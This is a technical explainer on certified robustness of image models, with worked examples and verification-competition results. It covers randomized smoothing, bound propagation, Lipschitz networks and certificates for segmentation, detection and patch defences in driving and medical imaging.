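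Changing the shape of the noise distribution does not remove the problem. Aounon Kumar and colleagues proved in 2020 that the largest certifiable radius shrinks at least this fast for a large class of distributions that treat every pixel independently. To hide small changes to every pixel, the noise must be strong enough to mask their combined effect, and noise that strong obscures the picture.

### Bound propagation and branching

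Bound propagation needs no random samples, but it requires access to the network's structure and weights. Most image networks alternate weighted sums with a function called a ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The method starts with the range of permitted values for each pixel and computes, layer by layer, a range for each neuron that must contain its output.

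A network with two neurons is small enough to do by hand. Suppose that one pixel of an X-ray may change by any amount x between −1 and 1, in some unit, and that the network computes:

h₁ = ReLU(x)
h₂ = ReLU(x + 0.5)
m = 0.6 + h₁ − h₂

The margin m is the score for "pneumonia" minus the score for "no pneumonia". The prediction is stable if m stays above 0 for every permitted x. The smallest value of m is 0.1, so the prediction is stable, but a verification tool has to prove this without trying every x.

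With plain intervals, h₁ lies between 0 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 1.5. The smallest possible m is then 0.6 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.9, so the proof fails. This bound is loose because the subtraction combines h₁ = 0, which requires x to be 0 or less, with h₂ = 1.5, which requires x to be 1. Each interval is correct, but the calculation ignores that both neurons depend on the same pixel.

Straight-line bounds keep part of that connection. Over the permitted range, h₂ is never above the line 0.75x + 0.75, and h₁ is never below the line ax for any slope a from 0 to 1. Substituting both lines gives m ≥ (a − 0.75)x − 0.15. With a = 1, this guarantees only that m is at least −0.4. With a = 0.75, the x terms cancel and the lower bound improves to −0.15, which is closer to zero but still negative, so it does not prove the prediction stable.

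Branching on the sign of x removes the remaining slack. If x is 0 or more, both neurons are active, so h₁ = x, h₂ = x + 0.5 and m is exactly 0.1. If x is 0 or less, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 0.5, so m is at least 0.1. The two cases cover every permitted x, so m is always positive, which proves that the prediction is stable.

| Method | Lowest margin it allows |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.90 |
| Straight lines, slope fixed at 1 | −0.40 |
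| Straight lines, best slope | −0.15 |
| Straight lines after one split | 0.10 |
| True minimum | 0.10 |

A neuron needs a split only if its input can be either positive or negative, but 30 such neurons can produce 2³⁰ cases, more than a billion. The best tools use branch and bound. They compute bounds for each case, drop the case if the bounds prove it safe, and split it further if they don't. For ReLU networks this search is complete, meaning that with unlimited time and exact arithmetic it ends in either a proof or a counterexample, an altered image that changes the answer.

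No known method can verify every ReLU network quickly. One set of test problems in the yearly verification contest translates random logic puzzles into ReLU networks, so that each network has a counterexample exactly when its puzzle has a solution. A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would also solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

### What the verification contests could prove

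The contest, VNN-COMP, has run every year since 2020. An instance consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. The organisers run all the tools on rented cloud computers of equal cost. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

Eight teams entered the 2025 neural network verification competition, and one withdrew during the evaluation. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half of the participants had voted for, and 9 extended ones. The networks ranged in size from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds, an automatic search for the best slopes, and branch and bound on graphics processors. It decided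 2,575 of the 2,699 regular instances, 1,493 by proof and 1,082 by counterexample.

It won again in 2026, against 12 other tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it decided 3,164 of 3,373 instances on the 24 regular benchmarks, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. These counts exclude the competition's 6 extended benchmarks.

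A success rate of 94 percent overstates what the tools can do for large image models, because almost a third of the 2026 instances involve a sentence classifier with about 4,000 parameters. The table gives the winner's results on that benchmark and six others.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | 2025: proved / refuted / undecided | 2026: proved / refuted / undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
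| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 433 / 647 / 0 | 418 / 662 / 0 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 / 47 / 0 | 139 / 47 / 0 |
| ViT (small photographs, transformer) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 / 0 / 75 | 123 / 0 / 77 |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 94 / 5 / 1 | 93 / 6 / 1 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 / 29 / 71 | 127 / 33 / 40 |
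| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 / 38 / 25 | 139 / 38 / 23 |
| VGG-16 (full-size photographs) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 17 / 1 / 0 | 18 / 0 / 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network, but some of its instances allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves little to search. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but more than a third of their instances remained undecided. A transformer multiplies computed quantities together, and these products are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU is. The two transformers have only two or three layers and label about 60 percent of clean images correctly, so current full-size transformers are well beyond what the contest has tested.

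The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks are harder than a random sample of images would be, because their designers removed the images that a basic tool could already verify. Many benchmarks also use new instances each year, so the rise from 100 to 127 proofs on CIFAR-100 may be partly due to easier images.

Branching accounts for many of the proofs. A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple, which tries an attack and then straight-line bounds without branching, found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs, while the winner found 1,982 proofs. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, so the comparison is not perfectly fair. On an object detector, where the tools had to prove that at least one box would still identify the same object, SuperSimple proved 8 of 72 instances and the winner proved 66.

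Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, usually by adding the computed bounds to the quantity that training minimises, but this lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe six networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained with a leading method of this kind, and three of these networks appear below. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, on which ordinary networks exceed 95 percent accuracy.

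| Network | ℓ∞ limit | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |

The wide network has lower certified accuracy at 2/255 than the standard network, but it is not necessarily less robust. If every undecided case turned out to be safe, certified accuracy would rise to 74.6 percent for the wide network and 72.6 percent for the standard one. An engineer who chose by certified accuracy would therefore be selecting partly for how easily the tool can verify a network.

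### Can the proofs be wrong?

A proof from such a tool is only as reliable as the tool's code. In 2025, one benchmark had 50 instances, each with a planted counterexample. The tools CORA and NeuralSAT still reported 18 and 12 of them, respectively, as proved. The counterexamples were hard to find with ordinary attacks, which is when a user would most depend on a proof.

Rounding causes subtler errors. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but real chips round every result. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that changed the model's answer on one machine but not on another. In 2025, the tool NNV reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances as proved. When the organisers allowed for a rounding difference of one in a million, counterexamples contradicted 19 of those results.

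False proofs are hardest to detect when nobody can find a counterexample. In a 2026 contest, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, while no other tool reported more than 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the images on which a strong attack succeeded, so there was almost no way to expose a false proof. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, which is a reason to treat its 77 extra proofs with caution.

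Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the second-placed tool in 2026, in two months by having an AI coding assistant write the program. It decided 3,108 regular instances, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Good verification software evidently now takes much less work to write. A long-term goal for Ladner and colleagues is that every tool should output a proof that a separate program can check, so that users no longer have to trust the tool itself, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

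### Lipschitz networks

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Smoothing also relies on such a limit. The proof above shows that Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. A Lipschitz network has the limit built into its layers, so it needs no noise or voting.

Let the network return a list of scores, one per class, and let L be its Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm. If A has the highest score and B the second highest, the gap between them is the score of A minus the score of B. A change δ to the image moves the whole list of scores by at most L‖δ‖. The gap shrinks fastest when the score of A falls and that of B rises by equal amounts, and each can then move by at most L‖δ‖/√2. The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2·L‖δ‖. No other class can overtake A any sooner, since all the others start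 further behind, so the prediction is stable for every change smaller than

r = gap / (√2·L).

If L is 1 and the top two scores are 2.12 and 1.30, the gap is 0.82 and the radius is 0.58, the same as in the smoothing example. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not change the radius, because the gap and L would both grow tenfold.

The hard part is finding a good value for L. The constant of a weighted-sum layer is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input, which can be computed as the largest singular value of the weight matrix. A ReLU has a constant of 1. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid upper limit for the network, but often a very loose one, because the input that one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a limit of 1,024, which makes nearly every radius too small to be useful.

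The problem appears even in the two-neuron network. Its two layers each have constant √2, so the product is 2. At x = 0 the margin m is 0.1, and the method guarantees stability only for changes up to 0.1/2 = 0.05. Branching proved stability for changes up to 1, and no change to x, however large, makes m negative.

Designers therefore build networks in which each layer has a constant of at most 1, for instance by using weight matrices that rotate their input without stretching it. Certifying a prediction then takes one run of the network and one division. The constant also holds for every input, so it supports global robustness. One design, the GloRo Net, abstains through an extra output that scores highest whenever the gap is too small for the required radius.

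### Choosing between the three

The methods differ most in when they need computation. A Lipschitz network needs it during design and training, while a smoothed classifier also needs it for every image.

| | Randomized smoothing | Bound propagation with branching | Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | True with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9% per image | Proof, if the tool is correct and rounding does no harm | Proof, with the same reservation about rounding |
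| Cost per image | Often 100,000 runs of the model | From about two runs for plain intervals to hours with branching | One run |
| Architecture | Almost any | Best for ReLU networks of moderate size | Layers with controlled constants |
| Main loss of accuracy | Noise hides detail | Training for tight bounds | The network cannot react sharply to small differences |

Smoothing may be fast enough for a hospital. On hardware that runs the model 1,000 times a second, certifying an X-ray takes 100 seconds, and several processors can share the work. Certifying every frame from a camera that records 30 frames a second would require 3 million runs a second. Lipschitz networks are fast enough for that, but Cullen and colleagues note that the Lipschitz approach often certifies smaller radii than smoothing and works with fewer architectures.

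Of the three methods, bound propagation gives the most flexibility in defining the set of changes. A verification tool can accept a different range for each pixel, such as a patch where pixels can take any value and a background that stays fixed, whereas smoothing with equal noise on every pixel treats all directions alike. Bound propagation is also the only one of the three that can produce a counterexample. If smoothing or a Lipschitz bound fails to certify an image, the engineer does not learn whether a harmful change exists.

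### Rotation, brightness and blur

Tilting a car camera by two degrees, or tilting an X-ray film, changes the pixels by more than any of the certified radii described so far. But a rotation is described by a single number, its angle, so smoothing can add noise to the angle instead of the pixels. The smoothed model g rotates the image by many random angles, runs f on each rotated image and returns the most common prediction.

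The earlier proof also applies to any type of transformation for which two in a row have the same effect as one with the sum of their parameters. Brightness changes meet this condition. If an attacker or a change in the weather brightens the image by b, and g then adds random amounts of brightness with standard deviation σ, f receives the same images as if the random amounts had been centred on b instead of zero. The change b shifts the noise distribution just as δ did, so the same formula gives the radius, now in units of brightness.

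This can certify changes that are very large in pixel terms. With σ = 0.1 and vote shares of 0.99 and 0.01, the radius is 0.23, almost a quarter of the range from black to white. In a 224 × 224 colour image, a change of that size has an ℓ2 size of about 90, more than 150 times the radius of 0.58 from pixel noise. The radius is so much larger because the certificate covers only a single line through the space of images. It does not apply to an image that is slightly brighter and also has one altered pixel, because that image lies off the line.

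| Transformation | Parameter | Do two steps add up? |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Amount added to every pixel | Yes, until values hit black or white |
| Contrast | Logarithm of the multiplying factor | Yes, with the same exception |
| Gaussian blur | Square of the blur's width | Yes, except near the image border |
| Shift by whole pixels | Distance | Yes, if pixels that leave one side re-enter on the other |
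| Rotation | Angle | Only approximately |
| Zoom | Logarithm of the scale | Only approximately |

Gaussian blur needs a different kind of noise because blur cannot be negative. If g draws the extra blur from an exponential distribution with average a, a similar worst-case argument gives a radius of a × ln(1/(1 − pA + pB)). With vote shares of 0.99 and 0.01, the certificate covers additional blur of up to about 3.9 times a.

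Rotation fails the condition because images are stored on a pixel grid. After a turn of 5 degrees, the new pixels fall between the old ones, so software has to interpolate their values, and the corners of the picture leave the frame. Turning the result by another 10 degrees requires a second interpolation, so the final image differs slightly from one made by a single turn of 15 degrees. Linyi Li, Maurice Weber and colleagues developed much of this theory in *TSS* (2021). They call transformations that combine cleanly "resolvable" and treat rotation and zoom separately.

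One solution is to cover the range of angles with a fine grid. An engineer rotates the image to each angle on the grid and uses ordinary pixel noise to certify each rotated image. The prediction is stable over the whole range if all the rotated images receive the same class and the image at any angle between two grid points lies within the certified radius of the image at one of those points. The engineer can check the second condition because the interpolation formula limits how far the image can move between grid points.

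The amount of computation grows quickly. Suppose a turn of 0.01 degrees moves the image by 0.58. Covering 10 degrees in both directions then takes about 1,000 grid angles. With 100,000 noisy copies per angle, that requires 100 million runs of the model. To keep the overall chance of error at 0.001, each of the 1,000 certificates must also have at most a one-in-a-million chance of error.

Bound propagation can also handle transformations, but how an engineer describes them matters. MetaRoom's designers calculated the lowest and highest value that each pixel could take as a camera moved, and required the tools to prove stability for every combination of values within those ranges. Most combinations are images that no camera movement could produce, which helps to explain why the movements are so small, for example 10 micrometres forwards or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. The high success rate in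 the contest table applies to movements of that size.

Another benchmark puts a second network in front of the classifier. That network takes a handwritten digit and a description of a slanting distortion and produces the distorted digit, so the tools can search over descriptions instead of individual pixels. Six tools in the 2026 contest decided all 72 instances, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for 8. The proofs cover the distortions that the second network can produce, and no one has proved that these include real distortions.

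Motion blur, which badly degraded the tissue classifiers and the camera-radar models, does not combine the way Gaussian blur does, where two blurs in a row equal one stronger blur. Averaging each pixel over a 5-pixel strip twice gives more weight to the middle, whereas a single 10-pixel strip weights all its pixels equally. An engineer certifying a model against motion blur therefore has to use a grid, with one more parameter if the direction of movement is unknown.

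## What has been certified so far in driving perception and medical imaging?

Most certificates apply to classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. A driving model must also locate the edge of the road and each pedestrian, and a hospital may want a tumour's outline as well as its type. Segmentation models label every pixel, and detection models draw a box around each object. Researchers have extended smoothing, bound propagation and Lipschitz bounds to these tasks, though so far only on research datasets and in simulation.

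### Labelling every pixel of a street scene

Cityscapes is a public set of street photographs in which people have labelled each pixel as road, car, person and so on. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) trained a Lipschitz version of a common segmentation network on these photographs. They certified that its average pixel accuracy, the share of pixels labelled correctly, is at least 81.80 percent on 1,024 × 1,024-pixel images when an attacker changes each image by at most 0.1 in ℓ2 norm.

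They compared this with SegCertify, a smoothing method that Marc Fischer and colleagues published in 2021. SegCertify takes a separate vote for each pixel and abstains where the vote is unclear. Massena and colleagues counted abstentions as errors because the rest of the car's software would have no label for those pixels.

| ℓ2 radius | Method | Pixels certified correct | Network runs per image | Time per image |
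|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz network | 81.80% | 1 | about 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | Smoothing | 53.48% | 60 | 59.8 s |
| 0.1 | Smoothing | 83.13% | 80 | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 77.34% | 1 | about 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | Smoothing | 38.91% | 60 | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | Smoothing | 84.84% | 120 | 63.3 s |

With enough noisy copies, smoothing certified more pixels than the Lipschitz network, but it took about 600 times as long. Going from 60 copies to 120 added only three seconds, so statistical tests for a million pixels probably took up most of the minute. Better software might speed them up. The comparison is also slightly uneven because the two methods used different networks and the smoothing figures come from only 100 images. When Massena and colleagues ran both methods on the same network, with small photographs of pets, smoothing needed more than 1,000 copies to beat the Lipschitz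 bound.

A tenth of a second per image is ten frames per second, a third of the rate of a camera that records 30 frames per second. Massena and colleagues measured that time on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and a car's computer may well be slower.

The image-level figure combines the certified radii of single pixels. The network outputs a single list of every pixel's class scores. If the network's Lipschitz constant is L, a change of size ε to the image moves the whole list by at most Lε. To change the label of a pixel i with certified radius rᵢ, an attacker has to move that pixel's scores by at least L·rᵢ. Each pixel has its own entries in the list, so the squares of these movements add up. The attacker can therefore change the labels of a group of pixels only if the sum of their rᵢ² is at most ε².

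To find the largest such group, the method sorts the pixels by radius, smallest first, and adds up the squared radii, stopping before the total exceeds ε². Pixels that are already misclassified have radius 0, so they count as errors without adding to the total.

Suppose an image has ten pixels, one already wrong and the other nine each with a radius of 0.06. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 might be able to change any one of the nine, so a pixel-by-pixel count would certify none. But each change uses at least 0.06² = 0.0036 of a squared budget of 0.1² = 0.01, so the attacker can change at most two pixels, and at least seven of the ten stay correct.

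The bound is pessimistic because it covers every pattern of changes to the scores, including patterns that no image could produce. When Massena and colleagues attacked 500 of the pet photographs, the gap between measured and certified accuracy widened as the attack budget grew.

The paper does not report the certified network's accuracy on unaltered images. The same Lipschitz design, trained for accuracy alone, labelled 92.07 percent of Cityscapes pixels correctly, compared with 94.41 percent for an ordinary network. But small changes to an image could alter the Lipschitz network's labels too easily for a useful certificate, so the certified network was trained to give up some accuracy for larger certified radii.

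Pedestrians occupy few pixels, so they have little effect on an average over all pixels. Performance on a single class is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU). For "person", this is the number of pixels that both the network and the human labellers marked as a person, divided by the number that either marked. The certified network scored 47.37 percent on unaltered images. Its guaranteed minimum was 31.76 percent at a radius of 0.01, 11.43 percent at 0.05 and only 3.83 percent at 0.1, even though the certificate protects more than four fifths of all pixels at that last radius.

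A radius of 0.1 is also very small for an image with 3.1 million values. An attacker could reach it by changing 650 of those values by one brightness level each. Random sensor noise of about one level on every value has an ℓ2 norm of about 7, or 70 times the certified radius.

### What a clinician could do with a bound on missed polyps

Massena and colleagues also certified a network that outlines polyps (bowel growths that can become cancerous) in colonoscopy images. They bounded the miss rate, the share of polyp pixels that the network fails to mark. The bound is 61.2 percent at a radius of 0.1, 76.8 percent at 0.2 and 87.1 percent at 0.3.

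These percentages are pixel rates averaged over the test images. A miss rate of 61 percent could mean that the network marks 39 percent of every polyp, which would still alert the doctor to each one, or that it misses 61 polyps in 100 entirely. The bound does not distinguish these cases, so a clinician could not use it to justify inspecting the bowel less carefully. The bound also does not limit false alarms.

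A certificate for a single image can be more informative. In one example, the network missed 1 percent of the polyp's pixels, and no change of size 0.25 could have raised that above 14 percent. Calculating a miss rate requires the correct outline, which nobody has during an examination, but Massena and colleagues also define a stability score that needs only the network's prediction. The network takes about 0.05 seconds per image, so software could show which outlines are stable while the doctor is still looking at the spot, and the doctor might then look again where the outline is fragile.

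Even so, a stable outline can be in the wrong place, and common problems in a colonoscopy, such as motion blur, bubbles and a dirty lens, change the image by far more than 0.1. The figures are probably more useful to a manufacturer comparing how two networks perform under attack.

Othmane Laousy and colleagues had earlier applied smoothing to medical segmentation in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023), using chest X-rays, images of skin lesions and colonoscopies. To recover some of the accuracy lost to smoothing, they cleaned each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, before passing it to the segmentation network. The certificate stays valid because the proof works for any model, including the diffusion model and segmentation network combined. The method requires running an additional large network on every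 copy.

Noor Hussein and colleagues' *PromptSmooth* (2024) addresses the same loss of accuracy in medical models that match images with written descriptions. It learns a prompt that helps the model handle noisy images, instead of retraining the model on them. Massena and colleagues concede that Lipschitz networks do not match the best smoothed models when computing time is plentiful.

### Why a box is harder to certify than a label

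A classifier returns a fixed number of scores, and its answer is stable as long as the same score stays highest, while a detector returns a list of boxes whose length depends on the image. An attacker can make a box disappear, create a false one, change a label or move an edge, so a certificate for a detector has to specify which of these changes it rules out.

Most detectors also propose many overlapping boxes for each object and then remove the duplicates through non-maximum suppression. This step keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats with the rest. Suppose a detector proposes two boxes for a pedestrian, one around the whole body with a score of 0.81 and one around the upper body with a score of 0.80. If a slight change to the image raises the second score to 0.82, the detector reports the smaller box instead. The bottom edge of the reported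 box jumps by many pixels even though the network's scores and coordinates barely changed, so a limit on how fast the network's output can change does not limit how far the reported box can move.

Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, list this step among the reasons why guarantees for detectors are hard to obtain, along with comparing boxes by IoU and predicting their coordinates. They say certified detection is still at an early stage. Their detector has a Lipschitz bound on the part that scores the boxes but none on the part that places them, and it has no certificate. In tests after adversarial training, it was up to 15 points more precise than a conventional detector under attacks that were not used to train either one.

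*VerifIoU* (2024) avoids non-maximum suppression by certifying a detector that draws only one box, around a runway. Bound propagation gives a range for each edge of the box. The method must then convert these ranges into a lower bound on the IoU between the predicted box and the true one.

Suppose the true box measures 100 × 100 pixels and each predicted edge may lie up to 5 pixels inside or outside the true edge. The overlap is then at least 90 × 90 = 8,100 pixels, and the predicted box covers at most 110 × 110 = 12,100. Combining these two extremes gives an IoU of at least 8,100/(10,000 + 12,100 − 8,100), or 0.58. This bound is too low because no single box has both the smallest overlap and the largest area. The real minimum is 0.81, which the 90 × 90 box produces. An engineer who needs an IoU of 0.7 could therefore get a certificate only by bounding the IoU as a whole. *VerifIoU* tested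 both approaches and found that this worked better than bounding each step of the arithmetic separately.

The object detector in the yearly verification contest also omits suppression. Kaulen and colleagues describe it as a simplified version of YOLO, a widely used detector, with a much smaller network and images of 52 × 52 pixels. It outputs 845 boxes for each image, and a proof requires only one of them to identify the object, so the proof can succeed even if any number of false boxes appear elsewhere in the image.

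### A turning car, seen by camera and lidar

In *COMMIT* (2025), Huang, Chu and colleagues published what they describe as the first certificates for detectors that combine a camera with lidar. The task is to detect the car in front while it turns by up to 30 degrees either way or stands anywhere between 10 and 15 metres ahead.

The certificates cover two properties: that the detector always reports the car with a confidence of at least 0.8, and that its three-dimensional box always has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box.

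Because a box consists of numbers, there is no class to vote on. The method instead adds noise to the image and to the lidar points, runs the detector on many noisy copies, and returns the median of each number. If a movement changes the image by an ℓ2 size of Mₓ and the lidar points by Mₚ, and the noise has standard deviations σₓ and σₚ, the combined change is

s = √(Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ²).

Dividing by the noise puts brightness and metres on a common scale. The median after a movement of size s on this scale is at least the Φ(−s) quantile of the noisy outputs before it. For s = 1, Φ(−s) is 0.16, so if at least 84 percent of the noisy copies gave a confidence above 0.8 before the movement, the median stays above 0.8 after it.

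A turn of 30 degrees corresponds to a very large s, so Huang and colleagues divided the full range of 60 degrees into 600 steps and took 1,000 noisy copies at each. Certifying one scenario therefore takes 600,000 detector runs, at an overall confidence of 95 percent. They also assumed that the sensor data never change more within a step than between its two ends, which they checked by experiment but did not prove.

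These results are from the preprint by Huang, Li and colleagues (2024). Each cell gives the share of scenarios with certified detection, then the share with a certified box position. All four detectors scored 100 percent on both measures when nothing moved.

| Detector | Sensors | Turn up to 10° | Turn up to 30° | 10 to 11 m ahead | 10 to 15 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 76% / 0% | 76% / 0% | 65% / 42% | 27% / 0% |
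| SECOND | Lidar | 0% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 89% / 100% | 50% / 53% | 68% / 79% | 61% / 48% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 55% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The paper's headline figures for turns of up to 30 degrees are certified detection in 100 percent of scenarios and a certified box in 53.23 percent, but they come from two different detectors, and a planner needs both guarantees at once. FocalsConv is certified to detect the car in every scenario but has no guarantee about the car's position, while CLOCs has a certified position in 33 of the 62 scenarios and certified detection in 31.

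Some of the zeros come from loose proofs and others from real failures. When Huang and colleagues tested FocalsConv with smoothing on turns of up to 10 degrees, it placed every box well, so a tighter proof might certify it. With turns of up to 15 degrees, they found an angle in every scenario at which its box was too far off. SECOND placed the box well at every angle up to 20 degrees, but its confidence fell below the 0.8 threshold at some angle in every scenario, so a lower threshold could have given a very different score.

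Combining sensors often helped, but FocalsConv did worse than the camera alone when the distance varied, so the benefit depends on how a detector merges the two sources. The evidence is also narrow, since the scenarios come from 15 places in one town of the CARLA driving simulator, with images of 64 × 87 pixels. Certifying a scenario requires sensor data for the same scene at every step of the turn. A simulator can supply this data but a moving car can't, so the certificate is a tool for testing before release.

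Certificates for lidar alone mostly cover classifiers that name one isolated object from its points. Yan and Yin list several that use random sampling or noise, including PointGuard and 3DeformRS. PointGuard classifies many small random subsets of the points and takes a vote. If each subset contains 16 of an object's 1,000 points and an attacker moves 20 points, about 72 percent of the subsets contain none of the moved points, so the attacker can influence at most about 28 percent of the votes. The label is stable if the winning class leads by more than about 56 percentage points. 3DeformRS instead adds noise to the parameters of a deformation such as a rotation. A car's lidar records a whole street, so the software must first work out which points belong to which object. These certificates do not cover that step.

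### Stickers on signs and objects

An adversarial patch is a small area, such as a sticker, in which the attacker can set each pixel to any value. The resulting change to the image can have a very large ℓ2 norm, so a certified ℓ2 radius is of little use against it. The leading defence, PatchCleanser, covers parts of the image with black squares and checks whether the predicted label changes.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies a masking defence to photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. It allows for one square patch covering 2.4 percent of the image, which is about 9 centimetres wide if the image shows an area 60 centimetres across. The defence uses 36 overlapping masks, arranged so that at least one completely hides the patch wherever it is. An image is certified if the classifier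 labels it correctly under each of the 36 masks alone and under all 630 pairs, which requires 666 runs of the classifier.

To prove the guarantee, suppose an attacker adds a patch to a certified image and mask A hides it. The classifier then gives the correct label under A alone and under A with any second mask. When the 36 single-mask labels disagree, the defence accepts a minority label only if it stays the same under every second mask, and otherwise returns the majority label. It always rejects a wrong minority label, because adding A as the second mask restores the correct one, so it returns the correct label when that is the majority. If the correct label is in the minority, the defence accepts it because the label under A stays the same with every second mask.

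| Classifier and training | Accuracy without the defence | Accuracy with the defence | Accuracy with the defence under tested patches | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 97.9% | 93.8% | 72.8% | 1.7% |
| Small network, trained on masked signs | 97.3% | 93.2% | 80.9% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 99.2% | 96.1% | 74.6% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-50, trained on masked signs | 97.9% | 93.7% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

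With ordinary training, the defence certified almost nothing, because a mask large enough to hide the patch can also hide the symbol in the middle of the sign. Without the digits, a speed limit of 30 looks the same as one of 80, and with the small network the defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test. Training on images covered with the same masks raised certified accuracy to 60 percent but lowered ordinary accuracy, measured with the defence on, by 2.4 points. Saxena and colleagues used 2,000 test images and trained each network once. They added all the patches digitally, so the figures may not carry over exactly to printed stickers.

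Certifying a sign in every frame from a 30-frame-per-second camera would take about 20,000 model runs a second. Labelling the sign without certifying it can take fewer, since the defence can stop after 36 runs on a frame if all the single-mask labels agree.

The certificate also applies to a clean image, whereas a car's camera may capture only images of the sign with the sticker on it. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that a patched image cannot pass the same test if the patch makes the undefended classifier mislabel it. Hiding the patch changes the label back, and the test requires the label to be the same with and without masks. The defence would still return the correct label, but the car would have no certificate for it during an attack. *MRCert* certifies patched images by checking combinations of up to four masks. Its certified accuracy on patched images is 35.1 percent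 on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, for patches 16 pixels wide. These checks add computation, since a set of 36 masks has 66,711 combinations of up to four.

For object detectors, the main danger is a patch that makes the detector miss an object. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) divides the image along many horizontal and vertical lines, blacks out the part on one side of each line and runs the detector on the other. If a line separates the patch from enough of the object, the detector finds the object in the part without the patch. On everyday photographs, with a patch covering 1 percent of the image, the better of the two detectors tested was certified for 68.0 percent of objects when the patch was far from the object, 55.2 percent when it was close and 22.5 percent when it could lie on the object itself. Average precision on clean images fell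 only slightly, from 93.9 to 92.6 percent.

These certificates guarantee that some box with the correct label touches the object. A box around the entire image would qualify, so a car could detect a pedestrian without locating them. Xiang and colleagues tried a stricter version that requires an IoU of at least 0.5, which works only for patches far from the object. It certified 34.9 percent of objects with the same detector and 48.3 percent with the other. Small objects are a problem for any such method because the patch can cover them completely. In one of their two main test sets, nearly half of the objects are smaller than the patch, and a pedestrian far down the road may be just as small.

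### Confidence scores in medical classifiers

Doctors often see a model's confidence as well as its answer, and an attack can distort the confidence without changing the answer. A model is well calibrated if it is right in 80 percent of the cases where its confidence is 80 percent, and likewise at every other confidence level. In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) try to certify calibration for medical image classifiers without retraining them.

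*CalCErt* sorts predictions into bins by confidence and calculates the largest gap between confidence and accuracy that a change of ℓ2 size up to R could cause in each bin. The limit is the sum of three terms:

- the gap measured on unaltered images
- an allowance for sampling error, √(ln(2/0.05)/(2m)) for a bin with m images, which is 0.14 for 100 images and 0.30 for 20
- L·R, where L is the steepest rate at which confidence changes with the input for any image in the bin

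Fillioux and colleagues tested it on 11 medical datasets with R = 0.1, under random noise and four attacks. On the eight datasets where training and test images match, the limit held in 90 to 99 percent of bins for the transformer networks they mainly used, compared with a third to a half for two simpler methods. The other three datasets show abdominal organs, and their training and test images differ. The limit held far less often on these, though it reached 93 percent of bins in one case. For ResNet-18, an older type of network, it held in 95 to 99 percent of bins on matched data and 23 to 57 percent on shifted data. The sampling term assumes that new images come from the same population as the old ones, so a hospital with different patients cannot rely on it.

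*CalCErt* also does not give a strict proof on matched data, because it estimates L from the gradient of the confidence at the original image, and the slope can be much steeper a short distance away. Suppose a two-class model computes a score s and converts it to a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and that an attacker can lower s by 70 per unit of ℓ2 distance. At s = 7 the confidence is 99.9 percent and the curve is nearly flat, so the gradient predicts a drop of at most 0.6 percentage points within a radius of 0.1. But the attacker can lower s to 0 within that radius, which reduces the confidence to 50 percent. The Lipschitz networks described earlier avoid this error because their limit on the slope holds everywhere.

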